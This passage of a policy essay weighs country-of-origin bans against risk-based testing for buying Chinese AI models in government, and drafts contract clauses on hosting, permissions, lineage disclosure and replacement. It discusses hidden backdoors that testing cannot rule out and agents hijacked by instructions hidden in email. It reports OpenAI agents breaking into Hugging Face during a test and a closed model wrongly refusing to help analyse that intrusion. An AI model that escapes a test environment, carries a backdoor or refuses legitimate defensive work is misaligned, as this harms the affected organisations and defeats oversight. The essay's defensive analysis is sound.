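Step 2 rules out the DeepSeek app for an American civil servant who wants to paste a draft contract into it (case A), because Chinese law applies to the operator. The Kimi app fails the same step for the same reason, so there is no need to test how either app behaves.

In case B, the civil servant uses DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud to summarize the contract. The operator is now acceptable, the model has no tools, and the civil servant can compare the summary with the contract. The agency should test whether the model leaves out important terms rather than assume the cloud company has done so. Microsoft states in its documentation that open-weight models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety evaluation to the customer, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out.

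A German ministry could reach a different result at step 2, because American law can compel the cloud company to hand over the ministry's data. The ministry could instead run the same weights with a German host.

In case C, the model's access is contained but the consequences of an error are high, since a summary that leaves out an allergy could injure a patient. The hospital may use R1 if a clerk checks every summary against the original letter and the doctor can still open that letter. The same conditions would apply to Llama.

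In Case D, whether a city could use the Kimi-based agent depends on the job. The city could use it to build a parks department website on a separate machine, after testing for hijacking and insecure code, but could not let it work directly on the system that pays housing benefit. If the vendor replaced Kimi with Llama, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the tests and the limits on permissions still would.

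In case E, an office that uses the Llama model to check sums in grant applications mainly needs to test the model's arithmetic. R1's part in the training doesn't rule the model out, even for a live, high-consequence job. That would change if DeepSeek itself had done the training, as it did for its own distilled Llama models.

| Case and use | Broad ban on DeepSeek's models | The procedure above |
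|---|---|---|
| A. DeepSeek app, draft contract | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same contract in the Kimi app | Allow | Refuse |
| B. DeepSeek weights on a US cloud, draft contract | Refuse | Allow after tests |
| C. DeepSeek weights on an isolated server, referral letters | Refuse | Allow with a check of every summary |
| D. Kimi-based agent, website on a separate machine | Allow | Allow after tests |
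| D. Kimi-based agent, live benefit payments | Allow | Refuse |
| E. Llama trained on R1's answers, checking sums | Unclear | Allow after tests |

The two approaches differ in both directions. The ban blocks two uses with little exposure and allows two with a great deal.

### Sample clauses

The first clause covers data location and the operator.

> The Supplier shall run the model only through companies and in countries listed in Schedule A. It shall not send prompts, files or answers to anyone else, including the model's developer, or use them for training. It shall disclose any agreement that it or its host has with the developer.

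"Send" avoids the gap that "transfer" can leave in case A. The last sentence covers a new kind of licence. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that customers might never see the terms. An American host could therefore have obligations to Moonshot that affect its customers.

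For isolation and permissions, the contract has to describe the machine as well as the model.

> The Supplier shall block every outgoing connection that Schedule B does not list. The model shall have access only to the files, accounts and commands in that schedule. A named employee of the Buyer shall approve each payment, deletion or outside message before it takes effect.

An employee who has to approve 500 actions a day will soon approve them without reading them. The schedule should therefore require approval for only a few actions, and remove the model's ability to do anything else that staff couldn't easily reverse.

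Lineage disclosure needs wording that a supplier can't satisfy by calling itself the developer.

> For every model the product can use, the Supplier shall state which existing weights the model started from, who changed them and how, and which models' outputs the Supplier knowingly used in training. The Supplier shall write "unknown" where it does not know. It shall let the Buyer's auditor test the weights.

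This clause would give the buyer the lineage record described earlier. American defence contracts may come to require something similar. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed tying Pentagon purchases to an AI bill of materials.

Retesting has to cover more than new weights, because compression or a changed instruction can also alter the answers.

> The Supplier shall give 14 days' notice before it changes the weights, compression, hidden instructions, filters or tools. The Buyer may repeat its tests, and the Supplier shall keep the old version running until the new one passes them. The Supplier may make an urgent security repair immediately if it tells the Buyer within 24 hours.

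The buyer should also return to step 3 of the procedure when a model is given a new tool. Otherwise an office could get approval for a model that only writes text and connect it to the payment system a month later.

The last clause is a replacement plan.

> The Supplier shall keep ready a second model, built on a different base model, that has passed the Buyer's tests. Once a year, the Supplier shall run the product on the second model for one working day. If the Buyer withdraws approval of the first model, the Supplier shall finish switching the product to the second model within 30 days.

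The practice day is worthwhile because replacement times vary widely. DoorDash's estimates ranged from almost no time to six months, and a buyer should find out where its own product falls before an emergency. Two models descended from Qwen would be a poor pair, since a newly discovered flaw in Qwen could affect both.

A buyer that holds a copy of the weights has some protection because, as IANS notes, it can keep using that model even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. But the buyer might not get the regular upgrades it expects. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

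### The case for excluding by country

The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, would use a much simpler rule. Their November report makes twelve recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contractors' government work, with only narrow waivers, and out of the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic tests of Chinese models.

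Others in Congress have asked for similar bans. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes a 2025 bill with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Senator Tom Cotton urged the commerce secretary to ban Chinese AI for contractors as well as agencies, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He argued that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

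Cotton is right about auditing, since a model can pass 10,000 tests and still respond to a trigger that none of them contained. Chinese law could also compel a developer to help plant one. An official who accepts both points can reasonably ask why the government should take any such risk when American models are available.

A rule based on country of origin is also easier to administer. If each review under the procedure above took two working days, a department with 300 software products would need 600 days, or nearly three years of one person's time. With an origin rule, the department could use one form to ask every supplier whether a Chinese company trained any of its weights. The rule also doesn't depend on an isolated server staying isolated. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes a similar point about commercial software, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence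 contractor.

The chairmen's other argument is about timing. A House committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that dependence on Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage and spreads security flaws even when no one in Beijing does anything.

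The Huawei comparison is partly convincing. The House committee is right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower. But replacing a model doesn't require crews to remove equipment, and DoorDash's estimates suggest that many replacements would be quick. Early rules on disclosure and replacement would avoid much of the later cost, whether or not the government also imposed a ban.

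### The case against

Opponents of a ban argue that a model's country of origin is a poor proxy for the risks that buyers face. Perplexity and Huawei both retrained R1, and a ban by country would treat their versions alike even though they differ enormously in what they will discuss. It would also exclude GLM-5.2 while allowing some older American models that are easier to hijack.

A ban also has to be enforceable, and origin is easy to hide. Enforcement has been difficult even for physical equipment. DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reported that Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) calls the global supply chain for AI software "incredibly difficult to audit". The one-question form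 looks simple mainly because it leaves out the work of checking the answer.

The same difficulty affects any rule that uses lineage, including the procedure above. But a firewall and a limited account protect the buyer even if the supplier has lied about the base model, while a government that relies only on origin has no other protection.

A ban also cuts off useful models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking. Staff then used GLM-5.2, running on their own machines, to do the analysis. The incident is a good argument for keeping such a model available to defenders, but a weaker one for using it everywhere, because a model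 that will discuss attacks also helps attackers.

A ban would hurt buyers who need an isolated machine (case C) the most, even though the risk to data is lowest there. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. An office that can use a hosted service has strong American closed models to choose from, but a hospital that wants no outside connection usually can't run those on its own server.

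Industry has lobbied on similar grounds. After US officials suggested restrictions, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. In December, BSA, the software trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models in general, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Many of these companies save or earn money from open models, so their letters are better evidence that the models are in demand than that they are safe.

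### Two proposals to test instead

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or foreign, should have to pass the same safety tests before it is sold or released in the United States. Regulators could withdraw a model that later failed. China already requires developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the public, so it could hardly call the same requirement unfair. On this view, excluding Chinese open models while accepting equally risky American ones is protectionism.

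The proposed tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, which are mostly dangers to the public. A model could pass all three and still slant a briefing on Taiwan, write insecure code for a Uyghur group or follow an instruction hidden in an email. Buyers would still need their own tests even if the government adopted the whole proposal.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, is closer to the chairmen's view of the danger. It argues that ignoring Chinese models would be a mistake, but that a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. A ban without published evidence would also look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

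The government would begin by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. It can do this quickly. According to the author, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took days. NIST would then turn the tests into voluntary standards for companies. Its guide to protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, began as a voluntary standard and is now a condition of defence contracts.

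If a model failed, the Commerce Department could use existing powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting it or sending traffic to its developer. The restrictions could vary by model, developer and use.

The article's weak point is that it counts backdoors among the things testers can measure. No existing test can certify that a model has none, so calling every model that passes "safe" would be an overstatement. The proposal works better as a way to set minimum requirements for slant, hijacking and code quality, with a separate rule for risks that tests can't rule out.

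Trump administration officials have discussed a lighter measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). This would discourage use without a new restriction, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

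*Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that labels would be meaningless without public test results. Labels would also need to name the host, because a customer who read only "this service uses Qwen" couldn't tell whether Airbnb ran the model in the United States or sent every chat to Alibaba.

### Excluding by origin only where it matters most

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The chairmen would bar utilities from using Chinese models for high-risk functions, but not for others. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would allow some restrictions based on a model's developer. They disagree mainly about federal uses where the model has little access and the consequences are modest, such as an isolated server that summarises letters.

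A simple calculation helps to place the line. Let S be what a buyer saves each year by using the Chinese model, p the extra chance that someone uses a backdoor in it that year, compared with the alternative, and D the damage that would follow. On these terms, excluding the model is worthwhile when

p × D > S

An agency that saves $200,000 a year and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 should exclude the model if the damage could exceed $200 million. The threshold would be $20 million if the chance were 1 in 100, and $2 billion if it were 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the actual probability, and these values are invented. The possible damage from an isolated program whose summaries a clerk checks falls below all three thresholds, while the damage from an agent that controls a national payment system could exceed them all. People can therefore agree on many cases without agreeing on how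 likely a backdoor is.

American law already has precedents for rules that combine origin with access. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, regardless of how well they worked. Its reasons were that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to the user's system. In January 2025 the department restricted certain technology for internet-connected vehicles if companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it.

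An agent with live access to an important system resembles antivirus software in having that access, while a model that writes summaries on an isolated machine does not. The Kaspersky decision therefore supports excluding Chinese models from the agent role much better than it supports excluding them from writing summaries.

A hybrid rule also has weaknesses. A manager who wants a cheap product may describe the consequences of an error as ordinary, so someone outside the purchasing team should do the grading. Access also tends to grow, and the clause on changes helps only if suppliers follow it and the buyer occasionally inspects the live machine.

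Waivers could bring the chairmen's rule close to the same result. If the government granted a standing waiver for isolated systems that only produce text, the veterans' hospital could keep R1 without seeking its own waiver. Individual waivers would be much slower, and they may not last. Koses records in *Workforce Guidance on FY2019 NDAA Section 889 "Part B"* that GSA's authority to grant waivers from an earlier ban on Chinese telecoms equipment expired in August 2022.

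On balance, the hybrid is the better rule for a government with competent technical staff. A ban by country is more defensible for defence and intelligence systems, where many uses fall in the high-consequence, live-access cell anyway and a grading error could do serious harm. It is also a reasonable temporary measure for an agency that can't yet tell which of its systems are isolated.

### Cost and small buyers

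Computing is a small part of the cost of testing. To detect a rise in insecure code like the one CrowdStrike reported, a buyer needs about 400 responses to each of two versions of a prompt. At 2,000 tokens per response and $1 per million tokens, the 800 responses would cost $1.60. But a programmer who spends three minutes checking each response would need 40 hours. If the vendor releases six versions a year, checking them all would take six working weeks.

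A town with two IT staff can't do this for every product. It can still get much of the protection cheaply by choosing a host it trusts, giving the model no tools and having staff check important answers. If it wants an agent with live access, it should buy one that a larger body has already tested, or wait until one is available.

Shared testing would spread the cost. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. 600 agencies would spend the same amount if each put $100,000 into its own tests. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have NIST and the Energy Department set up centres to evaluate models' capabilities and weaknesses. A central laboratory can't test every town's forms and databases, so each buyer would still have to try the product on a sample of its own work.

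Agencies can also share warnings. Under model purchasing rules posted by the Department of Energy (2025), an agency that has reasonable grounds to believe there is a substantial supply-chain risk must tell the council that recommends exclusions. If one agency's auditor found an undeclared base model, the others would not each have to discover it themselves.

The timing of a rule also affects how much it costs. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would stop federal agencies from buying certain foreign chips but would not make them remove equipment they acquired before 23 December 2027. A rule for AI should vary the deadline by exposure. An agency should block a foreign app the same day, because every prompt sends more data abroad, but it could let an isolated summarising program run until the contract ends.

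### False declarations

A vendor has a reason to lie about using a Chinese base model if the model saves it money and nobody is likely to check. For example, a false declaration might be worth $300,000 to the vendor. If the buyer audits one contract in ten and an audit detects nine out of ten false declarations, the vendor has a 9% chance of being caught. The expected penalty then exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than about $3.3 million, so cancelling a $1 million contract would not be enough.

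Auditing half the contracts would lower the necessary penalty to about $670,000. A government can't afford that audit rate for every chatbot, but it could for agents with live access and high consequences. Under the hybrid rule, a Chinese base model would disqualify only those agents, so their vendors have the most reason to lie about which base model they used.

The contract should make the supplier pay for a replacement and a penalty. It should treat an honest "unknown" differently from a false "none", or suppliers will learn to guess. It should protect employees who report a false record, since they may know about a base model that no outside test can identify. To check for undeclared teacher models, the auditor needs access to the training files and the supplier's bills for using other models.

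None of this will deter a supplier that has been deceived. An American vendor might buy a fine-tuned model from a contractor, receive a false account of its origin and pass that account on in good faith. Limits on the product's access would still reduce the damage.

### Harms that purchasing rules can't prevent

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, running on a DeepSeek model. A bank that had bought only American models would still have faced the same attacker using the same DeepSeek weights.

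A purchasing rule can't remove those weights from circulation. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A purchasing rule also can't stop the Chinese military from using Chinese models. IANS reports that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for four developers' models on a network with no internet connection.

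A government contract also doesn't cover what people do outside it. An official can paste a confidential letter into the Kimi app on a personal phone, which is a matter for staff rules and training. A traveller can ask an airline's chatbot about Taiwan and get a slanted answer from a model the government never bought. Chinese developers can keep training on American models' outputs whether or not any agency buys the resulting models.

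American models can cause some of the same harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without using any Chinese model, so a rule about foreign suppliers would not have prevented it. Organisations that might be attacked, whether by criminals or by an AI company's runaway test, have to rely on patched software, limited permissions and staff who notice an intrusion quickly.
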